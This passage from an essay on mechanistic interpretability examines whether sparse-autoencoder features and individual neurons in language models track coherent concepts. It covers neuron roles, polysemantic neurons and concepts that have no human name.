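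The result also depends on whether the search starts from the concept or the feature. A search for features that cover "tiger" will include one that fires on all tigers and all cars, but a search that starts from that feature will find "tiger or car". In artificial data, Zhang and colleagues chose the group of features that best matched each concept, then looked for the concept that best matched each group. For ReLU SAEs, the second search found a different concept in 83% of cases where the original concept's region contained another whole concept. It did so in 2.5% of cases where the original concept lay inside another's region and contained none.

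The main objection to this view is the disjunction problem. If a feature's concept is just the set of inputs that activate it, the feature can never be wrong. Defenders can reply that errors appear when we compare this set with a human concept. A miss is then a disagreement between the two concepts, which is all that someone building a filter needs to know. But this reply gives up the distinction between missing part of a concept and tracking a narrower one. "Detects neuroscience badly" and "detects neuroscience books well" become measurements of the same feature against different human concepts, and neither measurement shows what the feature is for.

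### The concept as a role in the network

Several recent studies of neurons focus first on a neuron's role in the network. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trace which other neurons drive a neuron and how later parts of the network use its output. They treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model they studied, most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the others.

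A neuron can have the same effect on inputs that look unrelated. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John, and a researcher who used only the activating texts might mistake the neuron for a bad detector of two unrelated topics. Similarly, Cammarata found that the apparently unrelated activations of a "Titanic" neuron often came just before the word "boat". The labelling tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text.

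However, a role describes what a unit does when it fires, and a miss is a case where it doesn't fire. If two neurons can supply "John" and only one fires, the role alone doesn't determine whether the other should have fired too. A supporter can reply that the standard is what the network needs to make its prediction. If another unit supplied the name, the neuron didn't need to fire, because the two units share the work. If no unit supplied it and the prediction suffered, something went wrong, although the fault might lie with the network as a whole.

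What counts as one role is also partly a matter of choice. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main role. But the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as "one thing". The "Titanic" neuron, for instance, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines.

Tigges and colleagues defend their focus on strong activations by showing that removing the weakest 92.2% in part of the network raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. But inneratom-ai (2026) found in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons on each token to stay within the same limit on loss. Ignoring weaker activations could therefore miss more of what neurons do in some models.

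The roles predict new behaviour, which is the best evidence that they are more than clever descriptions. Given a neuron's description, a language model could judge with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though this was an easy test because the alternatives were random text. More impressively, Tigges and colleagues used descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

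### Concepts without human names

A feature might also look unreliable because people have no word for what it detects. The neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars was long the standard example of an incoherent neuron. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* explains that, as far as anyone could tell, the neuron wasn't responding to any underlying feature that cats and cars share. But Cammarata now argues that it detects a V shape found in both, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

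The Chinese news article *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, published by Leiphone, reports that pointed fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water also activate the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. Cammarata's team found this by studying what suppresses the neuron as well as what activates it, and by improving the method that generates images to activate it. If the neuron were labelled "cats", it would miss round-faced cats and fire falsely on cars, but neither would be an error if it were labelled "V shapes". People already had a word for this concept, but researchers had been looking for objects instead of shapes.

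Other concepts are harder to name. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but the inputs are linked more by the neuron's training history than by a shared property. Zhang and colleagues found a pair of features, one for forms of "add" and one for verbs about sorting, that fire together on "add", "insert" and "delete". A rule for this group had an F1 of 0.94, although English has no everyday word for the group. Other pairs often fired together on inputs with no apparent shared meaning.

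In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines have different concepts and need new words to communicate about them. As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made them more varied. Both words express things that people wanted from the model, so the experiment doesn't show that people can learn a concept that began in a network.

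One objection is that any feature, however bad, could be defended as tracking "a concept we have no word for", because any set of inputs could be given a name, including "neuroscience, except for these 710 passages". Some researchers also doubt Cammarata's broader argument. Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that it was little more than a hunch.

The claim can be tested if people can learn the concept from examples and then apply it to new ones without consulting the network. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes an experiment in which Been Kim of Google DeepMind had chess grandmasters learn concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing system, by solving puzzles on board positions instead of reading explanations. Their performance improved, and their comments suggested that they partly understood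 the concepts, but it was hard to tell how completely.

SAE features would need a similar test, and the evidence so far is less encouraging. Tian and colleagues' annotators could not distinguish most of the texts that failed to activate a feature from the feature's examples. If these features track concepts without names, a few examples were not enough to teach the annotators where those concepts end.
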